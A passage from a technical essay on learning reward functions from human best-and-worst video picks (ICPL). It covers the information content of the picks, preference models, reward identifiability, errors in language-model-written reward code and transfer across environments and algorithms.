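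The length of the video may also matter. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses short segments of behaviour because it assumes, without testing this, that reliable preferences are hard to get for long ones. ICPL's volunteers compare whole runs, which are harder to keep in mind but can show a fall that a two-second clip would miss.

Preferences can also be stable but circular. Suppose a volunteer prefers humanoid A to B because it is faster, B to C because it is steadier, and C to A because it looks more natural. Their final choice then depends on the order of the videos. If they compare A with B first and then the winner with C, they choose C. If they start with B and C, they choose A, and if they start with C and A, they choose B. A simulated chooser never has this problem because it ranks policies by a single number. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated choosers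 don't capture circular preferences, or cases where a person can't rank the videos at all.

### What people compare

A volunteer who sees everything clearly may still judge by something other than the task. Yu and colleagues report that volunteers comparing humanoid robots considered posture as well as the time taken to cover the same distance, although the instruction mentions only speed. Volunteers could therefore pick a slower humanoid because it has a better stride. The person who wants a running robot may well prefer that one too, but the pick doesn't show whether volunteers chose it for its speed or its posture.

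Completion and naturalness can conflict. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings had low ratings for naturalness. Someone who has to pick the single best video must decide how to weigh the two, and two people following the same instruction could decide differently.

People may also judge what a behaviour could develop into. In the jumping task, the humanoid often got off the ground by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. In the first round, one volunteer instead chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. This was the wrong choice by any measure of height, but it makes sense if the volunteer was looking for the beginnings of a proper jump.

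The standard way to model comparisons, including that of Christiano and colleagues, leaves no room for this. It assumes that people compare the partial return of two segments, which is the sum of the rewards earned within each. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead, meaning how much a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If chance plays no part, the regret of a segment that starts in situation $s_0$ and ends in $s_n$ is

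$$V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at each step and $V^*(s)$ is the total reward the best policy would collect from situation $s$ onwards.

Suppose a robot stands five steps from a door and each step gives a reward of −1. One video shows it taking two steps towards the door and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. The best policy would earn a return of −5 from the starting point. After two steps towards the door it would earn −3, so the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. After two steps away it would earn −7, so the regret is 4. With these regrets, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98% of people would prefer the video of the robot approaching the door, which seems much more realistic. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences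 and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes the same point with a similar pair of segments, which also have equal partial returns of −2.

Knox and colleagues found that regret fitted people's actual preferences better than partial return, and that reward functions learned from those preferences performed better when the learning algorithm assumed the regret model. They left tests with deep learning to future work. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to get people to follow whichever preference model the algorithm assumes.

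Knox and colleagues' definition of regret assumes ideal behaviour after the segment ends. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, instead use what the agent would actually do next. They argue that people mentally continue an unfinished attempt and compare it with what the agent could have done instead. Someone who expects the robot to turn round after its two good steps might have a low opinion of those steps. Kim and colleagues draw on psychology research, and their experiments are with language models, so their claim is plausible but untested for people watching robots.

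The choice of model should matter less for complete runs, because partial return and regret predict the same preferences if both runs start in the same situation, chance plays no part, and the task is over when they end. ICPL shows whole runs, which come closer to meeting these conditions than one- to two-second clips do. But a run towards a distant target has no natural end, and the volunteer in the jumping task evidently thought about what the behaviour might become.

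Choosing a video because the behavior looks promising is sensible in the early rounds of ICPL, since the language model will then modify the winning reward function. It is a mistake in the last choice, when the person needs a policy that already works. Yu and colleagues asked volunteers for the best-performing video every time, so the volunteers had to decide for themselves how much promise should count.

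## How much does a choice of best and worst reveal, and what does it leave out?

Even a volunteer who judges every video well gives only two numbers per round. An answer with $n$ possible outcomes carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit.

| Answer | Possible outcomes | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two videos | 2 | 1 bit |
| Best of six | 6 | 2.6 bits |
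| Best and worst of six | 6 × 5 = 30 | 4.9 bits |
| Full ranking of six | 720 | 9.5 bits |
| Five rounds of best and worst, plus the final choice | 30⁵ × 5 = 121.5 million | 26.9 bits |

Real answers usually carry less information than the maximum, because reaching it requires all outcomes to be equally likely beforehand. If someone could predict the better of two videos with 90% confidence, the answer carries 0.47 bits on average. In the first humanoid round described above, two of the six robots mostly spun, so the worst was almost certainly one of them. That pick carried about 1 bit, instead of the 2.3 bits it could have carried if the five videos other than the best had been equally likely.

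A whole ICPL run carries 27 bits, slightly less than the 28 in a string of six random letters. The reward functions in that volunteer's run had five weights and, from round two, five temperatures. If the picks alone had to set all ten numbers, 27 bits would distinguish only about six values for each.

Yu and colleagues count an ICPL run as 49 comparisons, and they gave the preference-based methods in their experiments 49 comparisons too. Those methods train on each answer separately, so they could receive up to 49 bits, nearly twice as much as ICPL. The same number of comparisons can therefore provide different amounts of information, and here the difference favours the preference-based methods.

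### What reaches the language model

Six videos form 15 pairs, and picking the best and worst settles nine of them. The best video beats the other five, and each of the middle four beats the worst. The six pairs among the middle four remain open. In *An Introduction to the Application of (case 1) Best-Worst Scaling*, Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013) point out that the two picks give a full ranking of three options but a less complete one as the set grows. To rank more than 70 marketing journals, they showed people three at a time.

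The prompt in ICPL contains the code of only the best and worst reward functions, so the language model receives information about just one of the nine pairs. The prompt also says that each round produces one good reward function and one bad one, which leaves out the fact that the best one was chosen over five other candidates.

However, a pick also determines which program the model edits next. The chosen program's terms and weights carry over to the next round whether or not the model can infer why it was chosen. Even random edits could slowly improve the program this way, as long as the chooser kept picking the best results.

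Selection can also go backwards, because the chooser doesn't compare winners from different rounds until the end. This happened in the volunteer's humanoid run. The winner of round three scored 6.814, slightly more than the best candidate in round four and clearly more than the one the volunteer picked, which scored 6.363. The slower policy's reward function still became the good example for round five. The prompt did include reward traces for both winners, and their velocity terms may have hinted at the drop. But the two terms had different temperatures, so their values weren't directly comparable, and the volunteer had never compared the two videos. In round five the model restored the velocity temperature and the penalty weights from round three, and the score recovered. (Some of the drop may have been bad luck in training.)

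Comparing each new winner with the best so far would take four comparisons in total, as many as the final choice among five winners, so the volunteer could have caught the problem with no extra work.

### Same picks, different goals

Suppose a running coach and an animator each use ICPL to train a humanoid. The coach gives speed a weight of 0.8 and naturalness a weight of 0.2, and the animator does the reverse. Both see the same six videos and would rate them like this:

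| Video | Speed | Naturalness | Value to the coach | Value to the animator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The coach and the animator both pick video 1 as the best and video 6 as the worst, so the model gets the same prompt for both, even though they would rank the middle four videos in opposite orders. Suppose the model could write a reward function that leads to a speed of 10 and a naturalness of 6, or one that leads to a speed of 6 and a naturalness of 10. The first is worth 9.2 to the coach and 6.8 to the animator, and the second swaps those values. The prompt doesn't indicate which to write. Their picks will differ in the next round if both kinds of candidate turn up, but may not if only fast ones do.

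The picks also leave out the chooser's reasons. When the volunteer in the jumping task chose the humanoid that seemed to be trying to use both legs, the model received that humanoid's reward function as the good example, without the reason for the choice. The winning reward functions from the first five rounds all have the same four terms, for upward movement, horizontal drift, force at the feet and the position of the leg joints. None of these terms compares one leg with the other. The model mostly changed temperatures, and the one for force at the feet went from 10 to 1, 5, 0.1 and then 0.5, which looks like guesswork. The humanoid did learn to jump with both legs, so selection seems to have worked without a description of what the volunteer wanted. A sentence of explanation would probably have helped, and Yu and colleagues suggest adding explanations in future work.

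### The theory of best-worst choice

Researchers in marketing and health have long used best and worst picks in surveys, and they have worked out what one can infer from them. Marley and Louviere (2005), in *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices*, developed three overlapping classes of models for how the two picks are related. One well-known model is maxdiff, which Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008) restate in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*. It gives each option $x$ a positive value $b(x)$. The probability that a person picks $x$ as the best and $y$ as the worst from a set $X$ is

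$$P_X(x, y) = \frac{b(x)/b(y)}{\sum_{r \neq s} b(r)/b(s)},$$

where the sum covers every ordered pair of options in the set. People behave as if they look at all possible pairs and tend to choose the one with the biggest gap.

Suppose three humanoids have values of 4, 2 and 1. The six possible answers have ratios of 4, 2, 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 9.25. The person therefore gives the expected answer (the first humanoid as best and the third as worst) 43% of the time, and the exact opposite 3% of the time. Most software uses a slightly different version, in which the person picks the best option first and then the worst of the rest. Yu and colleagues also describe the volunteer's task this way. With the same values, this version gives the expected answer 38% of the time.

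Values of 400, 200 and 100 would lead to the same probabilities, since only the ratios matter. So no number of best and worst picks can reveal whether the options are any good. If all six humanoids fall over, the volunteer still has to pick one as the best, and the model still receives that humanoid's reward function as the good example.

The ratios measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another, but estimating them takes repeated choices that aren't perfectly consistent. Louviere and colleagues explain that the theory requires people to make errors, because it infers the strength of a preference from how often they choose against it. Someone who always picks A over B reveals only that they prefer A, not by how much. In one of the team's studies, 420 people from Sydney compared six weekend destinations in ten sets of three, so each person saw each destination five times. An ICPL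 volunteer sees each video in one set, and sees only the winners again at the end. A simulated chooser never makes an error, so its picks would reveal only an order, however many times it saw each video.

Asking people which part of a behaviour they liked best may not reveal how much they care about that part. Marley and colleagues looked at surveys that ask for similar choices. In one, patients saw a description of a dermatology appointment and picked its best and worst features, such as the doctor's expertise or the waiting time. A patient who picks expertise as best may care a lot about it, or this doctor may be unusually expert. If a feature's influence is its importance multiplied by its value, an importance of 2 and a value of 3 give the same result as an importance of 3 and a value of 2, so a single task of this kind can't separate the two. Likewise, a volunteer who names speed as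 the best thing about a run might not care much about speed if the robot is extremely fast.

In *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, de Palma and Kilani (2023) assume that the best and worst picks come from the same ranking. Luce's choice axiom holds that the relative chance of picking A or B doesn't depend on what else is in the set. They prove that best and worst picks can't both follow this rule unless every option is equally likely to be picked as best, so even in theory a worst pick isn't simply a best pick in reverse.

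A volunteer might use two standards, picking the fastest humanoid as the best and one that fell as the worst. The model would have to infer two reasons from one pair of programs. Checking for this is difficult. Doignon (2023) reports in *On the best-worst choice model of Marley and Louviere* that, for four options, a complete test of whether choice frequencies fit the random utility version of the theory involves 26 equations and 144 inequalities. The problem was still open in 2023 for more than four options, and ICPL uses six.

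The choices also can't show disagreement between people, because only one person chooses in each run. If the coach and the animator took turns, the model would get inconsistent choices with no indication that they came from two people.

### Why more comparisons may not help

Ordinal feedback gives only an order, while cardinal feedback also shows how big the differences are. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm can always find the best language model from ordinal comparisons of its answers, however many comparisons it has. Their proof also applies to robots.

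Suppose two people agree that policy A is better than policy B on flat ground and that B is better on stairs. One lives in a bungalow and prefers A overall, and the other lives in a three-story house and prefers B. If they compare the policies separately on flat ground and on stairs, they give identical answers. An algorithm that receives only these answers must choose the same policy for both people, so it is wrong for one of them. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because the two people will keep agreeing.

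Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two language models. One corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 to the user. The other does slightly better on two other prompts, and each improvement is worth 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is worth far more. Trade-offs like this occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples during an ordinary training run on comparisons, the model ended up worse on 27% of them than it was at the start.

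Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often people choose an option, which the Bradley-Terry model uses to infer the strength of a preference, can fail to show how much an improvement matters. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100%, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair of answers, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency.

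Their solution is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected amounts for over 25,000 pairs, and participants reported that each pair took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In one test, people said which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on only three prompts. An algorithm that used the amounts chose the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and one that used plain comparisons did so in 83%. The theorem rules out an algorithm that is always right, but the one that used plain comparisons was still right most of the time in this test. People didn't actually pay the amounts they stated, so they may have answered carelessly.

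ICPL avoids part of the problem because volunteers compare whole policies. Someone who sees both robots on flat ground and on stairs can pick the one they prefer overall. The problem comes back if the videos show only flat ground, or when the language model writes the next candidates and has to set how much speed to give up for a more natural stride.

### What the language model already knows

The picks carry so little information that most of what ICPL needs has to come from elsewhere, most likely from the language model's prior knowledge combined with the task description and the simulator's code.

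Learning from comparisons without such knowledge takes many more of them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) tested a method for finding the best settings of a mathematical test function from comparisons alone. With ten parameters, the method got 4,000 comparisons, even though it selected pairs that were likely to be informative. The volunteer's humanoid reward function also had about ten adjustable numbers, and ICPL uses 49 comparisons. This is only a rough guide, because the test function is deliberately difficult and a reward function doesn't need perfect settings.

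Yu and colleagues measured the model's prior knowledge more directly with an open-loop baseline, which samples 30 reward functions with no feedback between rounds and keeps the best. In the humanoid task, the best of five baseline runs scored 8.3, compared with 9.2 for the best of five ICPL runs with a simulated chooser. Picking the best of the baseline's 150 reward functions provides at most 7.2 bits of information, while the picks in five ICPL runs provide up to 134. So the model's prior knowledge and a little selection were enough to reach 90% of ICPL's score. Feedback made a bigger difference in some other tasks, but in the two simplest the model wrote a correct reward function without any.

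A good prior reduces how much information the chooser has to convey. If the model assigns a goal probability $p$ before seeing any picks, singling out that goal takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A goal with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, 1% takes 6.6 bits, and one in a billion takes 30 bits, which is more than the picks in a whole run can convey. If the model assigns the goal zero probability, no number of picks is enough.

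The prior therefore helps people who want what most people want. The instruction in the humanoid task mentions only speed, but the volunteer's first winning reward function also had a term for staying upright and three small terms meant to limit force, extreme joint angles and large actions. Most people who want a running robot would be glad to get these terms without asking for them.

A language model may also be able to estimate roughly how much different things matter, which a choice of best and worst doesn't convey. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted their test examples by the amounts people would pay, training on those amounts beat training on plain comparisons by 4 percentage points. When they weighted the examples by importance ratings from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the advantage was 3 points. This is indirect evidence that the model's ratings have something in common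 with how much people value things.

### When the prior replaces the person's intention

The same knowledge is a problem for someone with an unusual goal. Suppose a person wants the humanoid to run in a crouch, but the task description specifies only speed, and the model initially assigns 19 times as much probability to the person wanting an upright run. Suppose also that each pick is twice as likely if the person wants a crouch. The odds for an upright run are then 19 to 2 after one pick and 19 to 16 after four. With five rounds, only the picks from the first four can influence later candidates, so the person could choose consistently and the model could still rate an upright run as the more likely goal.

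Language models don't literally calculate these odds, and selection can make up for some of the problem. If a crouching humanoid appears and the person picks it as best, its reward function becomes the starting point even if the model infers the wrong reason for the choice. But a model that predicts people will want an upright run will rarely write a reward function that leads to a crouch. Adding "in a crouch" to the task description would solve this case. The problem is harder to solve when the person can recognise the right movement but can't describe it, which is the situation ICPL is meant for.

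The jumping task shows that picks can overcome the default, which in that case was the jump with one leg lifted. Yu and colleagues report that a chooser who only cared about getting off the ground would probably have picked it, and that the reward functions behind it improved little in later rounds. The volunteer avoided this with the unusual pick in round one, which was possible only because one of the six candidates moved differently. (The default may also have come from training, since lifting a leg is an easy way to earn reward for upward movement.)

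The animator, however, could pick correctly every time and still end up with the coach's robot. The instruction to run as fast as possible suggests that speed matters most, and the animator's first picks were the same as the coach's, so the model may go on to write only fast candidates.

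## Does preferred behaviour show that the reward function behind it is right?

Suppose the humanoid in the last video runs just as the volunteer wanted. The volunteer has approved how it moves, but has never seen the code for the reward function used to train it. ICPL produces both that code and the trained policy. Someone who only needs the policy, in the same simulator, can ignore the code.

The reward function itself matters when someone reuses it. An engineer might use it to train a heavier robot, pair it with a newer learning algorithm, or change one of its weights to make the robot gentler. The language model also builds on it in every round. In these cases, approval of the behaviour helps only if it also holds for the reward function, and often it doesn't.

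### Different programs, same behaviour

The simplest way to get a different reward function with the same best behaviour is to multiply every reward by a positive number $c$, so that $R' = cR$. If one run earns more than another under $R$, it also earns more under $R'$.

Another way is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Give every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for taking action $a$ and moving from $s$ to $s'$ like this:

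$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a run of $n$ steps, the potentials of all the situations in between cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R_t + \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Situations that end the task have a potential of zero, so the total reward of every completed run from the same starting point changes by the same amount, and the ranking of those runs doesn't change.

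Suppose the robot stands five steps from a door and gets −1 for every step. If we add the change in a potential equal to minus the distance to the door, without discounting, a step towards the door earns $-1 + 1 = 0$ and a step away earns $-1 - 1 = -2$. Walking straight to the door now earns 0 instead of −5, and stepping back once before walking to the door earns −2 instead of −7. Both totals rise by 5, so the direct route is still better by 2. But someone who read the code for the two reward functions would think they described different goals, since only one of them depends on the direction in which the robot walks.

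Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much various kinds of data leave undetermined, even when there is no limit on how much of it one collects:

| Data | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Comparisons of whole runs, with errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula | Shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and the rewards for steps that no run can reach |
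| Comparisons of whole runs, with no errors | All of the above for comparisons with errors, plus the scale of the rewards, and possibly more |

In their framework, data is sufficient for a purpose if any two reward functions that fit it equally well give the same result for that purpose. Most of the data they studied is sufficient for finding the best policy in the environment it came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend on chance, because they reveal only the order of a person's preferences. If someone prefers sprinting to jogging and jogging to falling, that order doesn't show whether they would prefer jogging to a gait that results in a sprint nine times out of ten and a fall otherwise.

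The last part of the middle row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to reuse a program. If the simulator has no stairs, comparisons don't constrain how the reward function scores behaviour on stairs. The rows also describe best cases with unlimited data, whereas an ICPL volunteer provides at most 27 bits and sees only policies from a single, imperfect training run.

### What the chosen programs contain

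Yu and colleagues print the reward function behind each of the volunteer's five picks in the humanoid task. Let $v$ be the forward speed and $u$ the uprightness of the torso, which is 1 when the humanoid is upright and 0 when it is horizontal. Let $F$, $P$ and $A$ be the total sizes of the joint forces, the joint angles and the actions. The reward function from round one is then

$$R = (e^{v} - 1) + 0.5\,(e^{u} - 1) - 0.01\,e^{-F} - 0.01\,e^{-P} - 0.01\,e^{-A}.$$

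In the code, the last three terms are named "force penalty", "unnatural pose penalty" and "action penalty". Yu and colleagues describe them as penalties on excessive force, extreme joint angles and large actions, but the arithmetic doesn't match that description. $e^{-F}$ is 1 when the joints exert no force and shrinks towards 0 as the force grows. Subtracting it lowers the reward by 0.01 per step for a limp humanoid and by almost nothing for a forceful one. The other two terms have the same problem, so all three penalise the humanoid for moving gently. To discourage force, the program would have to add these terms instead of subtracting them.

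The mistake probably came from combining two steps that are each reasonable. Summing the forces gives a penalty, which a program should subtract. The prompt also recommends putting components through an exponential, and a minus sign in the exponent turns the penalty into a bonus for using little force. The model did both, kept the old name, and subtracted the result. In the published run with a simulated chooser, the small-actions term has a similar shape, but the program correctly adds it.

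The error persists through all five rounds. In round two, the model lowered the three temperatures from 1 to 0.1 and wrote in its comments that this would make the terms more significant. For a humanoid whose joint forces add up to 1, the change reduced the force term from 0.004 to practically zero. In round three, the model raised the temperatures a little and doubled the weights. In round four, it cut the weights from 0.02 to 0.015, though its comments call this a slight increase. The best candidate of that round, which the volunteer didn't choose, has the same reversed signs. The comments suggest that the model had identified the terms as having no effect, but it only changed their numbers instead of deleting them, which would have removed the error.

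*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six similar systems and reports diminishing returns from extra rounds, probably because later rounds mainly tune coefficients and rarely change a program's structure.

The volunteer couldn't have caught the error, because the reversed terms are far too small to see. This is the reward function from round five, with its values for an upright humanoid running at 5 metres per second:

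| Term | Formula | Value per step |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | $e^{v/1.1} - 1$ | 93.2 |
| Uprightness | $0.5\,(e^{u/0.65} - 1)$ | 1.8 |
| Force | $-0.02\,e^{-F/0.25}$ | between −0.02 and 0 |
| Joint angles | $-0.02\,e^{-P/0.3}$ | between −0.02 and 0 |
| Actions | $-0.02\,e^{-A/0.3}$ | between −0.02 and 0 |

Running less than a millimetre per second faster would add more reward than the three reversed terms can subtract in total. Even the uprightness term has little effect. At this speed, tipping from vertical to horizontal would reduce the humanoid's reward by 1.8 per step, which it could make up by running 2 centimetres per second faster. The humanoid stays upright mostly because it can't run lying down. So although the program has five terms, in practice it rewards little besides speed. Training with a corrected version would almost certainly produce the same runner, and nobody could tell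 the two programs apart by choosing between videos.

The difference would show up if someone relied on the names. An engineer who wants a gentler robot might raise the weight of the "force penalty" to 10 and its temperature to 20 to make it matter. A humanoid with a total joint force of 20 would then lose $10e^{-1} = 3.7$ per step, while one with a force of 40 would lose only $10e^{-2} = 1.4$, so the change would encourage the robot to use more force.

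The jumping task has a similar problem. Its reward function includes a term for the knees and ankles, with a comment that it "encourages proper leg extension and contraction". The term is $e^{-|q|/T}$, where $q$ is the average position of six leg joints and $T$ is a temperature. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the joints average out to their neutral position. If the humanoid bends both knees by 1 radian (57 degrees) and keeps its ankles still, $q$ is a third of a radian, and the term drops to 0.04 at the temperature from round one. The term therefore gives the most reward for keeping the legs neutral. In the first four rounds, bending a knee one way and an ankle the other could cancel out. From round five on, the program averages absolute positions, so every bend lowers the reward from this term.

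The humanoid learned to bend its legs anyway, probably because the term for upward movement outweighed the leg term. With the temperature from round six, the upward term is $e^{0.03/0.03} = 2.7$ when the torso rises 3 centimetres in one step and 1 when it doesn't rise. The gain of 1.7 is more than the leg term can subtract in a step.

Another term in the same program, $e^{-d/T}$, discourages horizontal drift. Here $d$ is the distance the torso drifts in one step and $T$ is the temperature. The term is labelled a penalty in the code but is added to the reward, which is correct in this case because the term is highest when the humanoid stays in place. In round four the model raised $T$ from 0.05 to 0.1, with a comment that this would penalize horizontal movement more. For a drift of 5 centimetres, the humanoid loses $1 - e^{-1} = 0.63$ at the old temperature and $1 - e^{-0.5} = 0.39$ at the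 new one, so the change penalized drift less. In round five the model went back to 0.05.

These errors don't mean the volunteers chose badly, since they judged how the humanoid moved, and it moved well. But the errors weaken one of the main arguments for writing reward functions as code, which is that people can inspect them. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) make that argument for self-driving cars, where they consider readable reward functions more suitable than a neural network because safety is critical. People can find errors like these in readable code, but they still have to work through the arithmetic, because names, comments and even a published description can be wrong in the same way.

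### Moving a reward function to another environment

Hazra and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of whether a reward function works in a new environment. In their system, a language model evolves reward functions guided by people's comparisons of videos. They took their best reward function for driving and trained new agents on it from scratch in two unfamiliar simulated environments. The first had lanes, a completely different landscape and about as much traffic as before. The second had more traffic, with several cars manoeuvring.

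In the environment with familiar traffic, the agent lasted about 1,146 of 1,500 steps on average. In the busier one, the results were much worse:

| Driver | Average steps lasted, out of 1,000 | Hand-written fitness score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| Agent with REvolve's reward function | 135 | 0.68 |
| Agent with Eureka's reward function | 99 | 0.57 |
| Agent with an expert's reward function | 71 | 0.48 |

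REvolve's reward function was the best of the three in both places, but an agent that lasts 135 steps can't drive in that traffic. This barely shows in the fitness score, because the agent got 91% of the human's score despite lasting only 14% as long.

It isn't clear that the reward function caused the failure. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the part of the agent that processes images sometimes missed oncoming cars. That would explain why all three agents failed, because an agent that can't see a car can't avoid it, whatever its reward function. But the agents may also have failed because none of the reward functions had the right incentives for dense traffic, which nobody had needed to check before. Training an agent with better vision on the same reward function would help to distinguish these explanations. Hazra and colleagues didn't repeat the test with their humanoid, because its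 simulator offers only one version of the environment.

Skalse and colleagues prove that preferred behaviour cannot, in general, guarantee that the reward function behind it is right. Suppose that when a humanoid steps onto a mat, it stays upright half the time and falls half the time. A sensible reward function gives 10 for staying upright and 0 for falling, and a perverse one gives the reverse. The average reward is 5 either way, so the agent's best policy is the same under both. If the mat is replaced with one that has a better grip, on which the humanoid stays upright 90% of the time, the average becomes 9 under the sensible reward function and 1 under the perverse one.

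Their theorem generalizes this. Whatever average rewards we choose for the actions whose consequences differ between the old environment and the new one, some reward function gives those actions exactly those averages in the new environment and is equivalent to the true one in the old environment. The problem comes from rewards that average out in one environment but not in another. Shaping and scaling don't cause it, since they preserve the best policies in every environment. The proof needs reward functions that depend on where each step leads, as the jumping one does.

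The theorem describes what choices alone can guarantee. Real programs will usually do better, because a language model is unlikely to write one that rewards falling. The volunteer's picks couldn't have ensured that a reward function transfers well, so if it does, that is mostly because of whatever made the language model write sensible terms. The reversed force penalty shows that the model doesn't always write them.

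### Changing the learning algorithm

A reward function can also stop working when the environment stays the same and only the training changes. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call this overfitting. They consider a reward function overfitted to a setup if another does worse in that setup but better across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments.

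Booth and colleagues ran their test on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its task score is the number of steps, out of 200, when it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They compared 5,196 of these functions while varying the discount factor, the learning rate (how far each experience changes the agent) and the learning algorithm.

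When the researchers ranked the reward functions by the task scores of the resulting agents, the rankings from different setups were largely uncorrelated. Some reward functions did very well in one setup and badly in another. To check that this wasn't luck, the researchers trained 1,000 more agents on the most extreme cases. There were only four numbers to adjust, which left little room for overfitting, so a program with ten could well be more vulnerable.

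Multiplying rewards by a constant is harmless in theory, but Booth and colleagues suggest that in practice very large rewards could keep an agent with a high learning rate from settling on a policy. The volunteer's humanoid program gives a reward of 93 per step at 5 metres per second and about 580 at 7, so the scale of its rewards changes a great deal during training.

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, settings and a reward function for the same kind of grid. Of these, 68% overfitted their reward function to their algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy wasn't the one they intended. The experts tended to score each situation by how good it seemed, whereas an agent adds up rewards over time.

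For example, suppose an expert assigns a reward of 1 to a step without hunger, 0.9 to a step when the agent is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 to a step when it is both. The order is sensible, but with these values the best policy can be never to eat. If the food is six steps from the water, an agent that goes back and forth earns 0.9 on each step to the food, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating, and 0 on each step back once it gets thirsty, which averages 0.7 per step. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking averages about 0.8.

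A volunteer watching videos would notice an agent that never eats, so in that respect judging trained policies is safer than scoring situations one by one. But a video only shows what the agent has learned so far. If training stops before the agent discovers that staying by the water earns more reward, the video will look fine even though the reward function is wrong. Someone who later trains an agent on the same reward function for longer, or with a better algorithm, may get one that stays by the water and starves.

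ICPL trains every candidate with PPO and the benchmark's own settings, so a volunteer's choice provides no evidence about how a reward function would work with any other combination of algorithm and settings. Anyone who publishes a reward function should at least publish the settings with it, but this is not the norm. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers closely and found that only one thoroughly described the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions for ending a run and the length of a time step.

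### Treating a choice as evidence about one environment

If a choice only shows what someone wants in the environment where they made it, a system could take that into account. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating a reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. It assumes designers tend to pick reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind.

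Write $\tilde M$ for that environment, $\tilde R$ for the reward function the designer picked, and $R^*$ for the one that captures what they really want. Then

$$P(\tilde R \mid R^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[R^*(\xi)]\big),$$

where $\xi$ is a run of an agent that optimizes $\tilde R$ in $\tilde M$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the designer picks well. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible $R^*$:

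$$P(R^* \mid \tilde R, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde R \mid R^*, \tilde M)\, P(R^*).$$

These formulas depend on the chosen program only through the behaviour it produces. So if two possible goals rate all the behaviour in $\tilde M$ the same way, the choice doesn't change their relative probability.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a target on a map of dirt and grass. The designer rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The test map is 5% lava, which the designer never thought about. A robot that follows the reward function literally may drive straight through the lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design treats the value of lava as uncertain, because any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour on the training map. It samples goals that fit the designer's choice, scores each step by the goal that rates it lowest,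 and goes around the lava.

This worked reliably when the robot could identify lava. It also helped when the robot had only 50 noisy sensor readings and no label for lava, but it did worse if the designer had defined the rewards using a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target. The resulting behaviour then depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the readings. The robot had to find weights on the readings that matched this behaviour and estimate how uncertain to be about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that caution also has a drawback, since the same robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

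Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, applied the idea to a designer who chooses from a small set of candidate reward functions, which makes it a close relative of ICPL. If the person picks candidate $i$, the probability of each possible goal becomes

$$P(R^* \mid i) \propto P(R^*)\, \frac{e^{\beta G_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta G_j}},$$

where $G_i$ is the average total that $R^*$ would give to runs of the policy trained on candidate $i$, and the sum covers all the candidates on offer.

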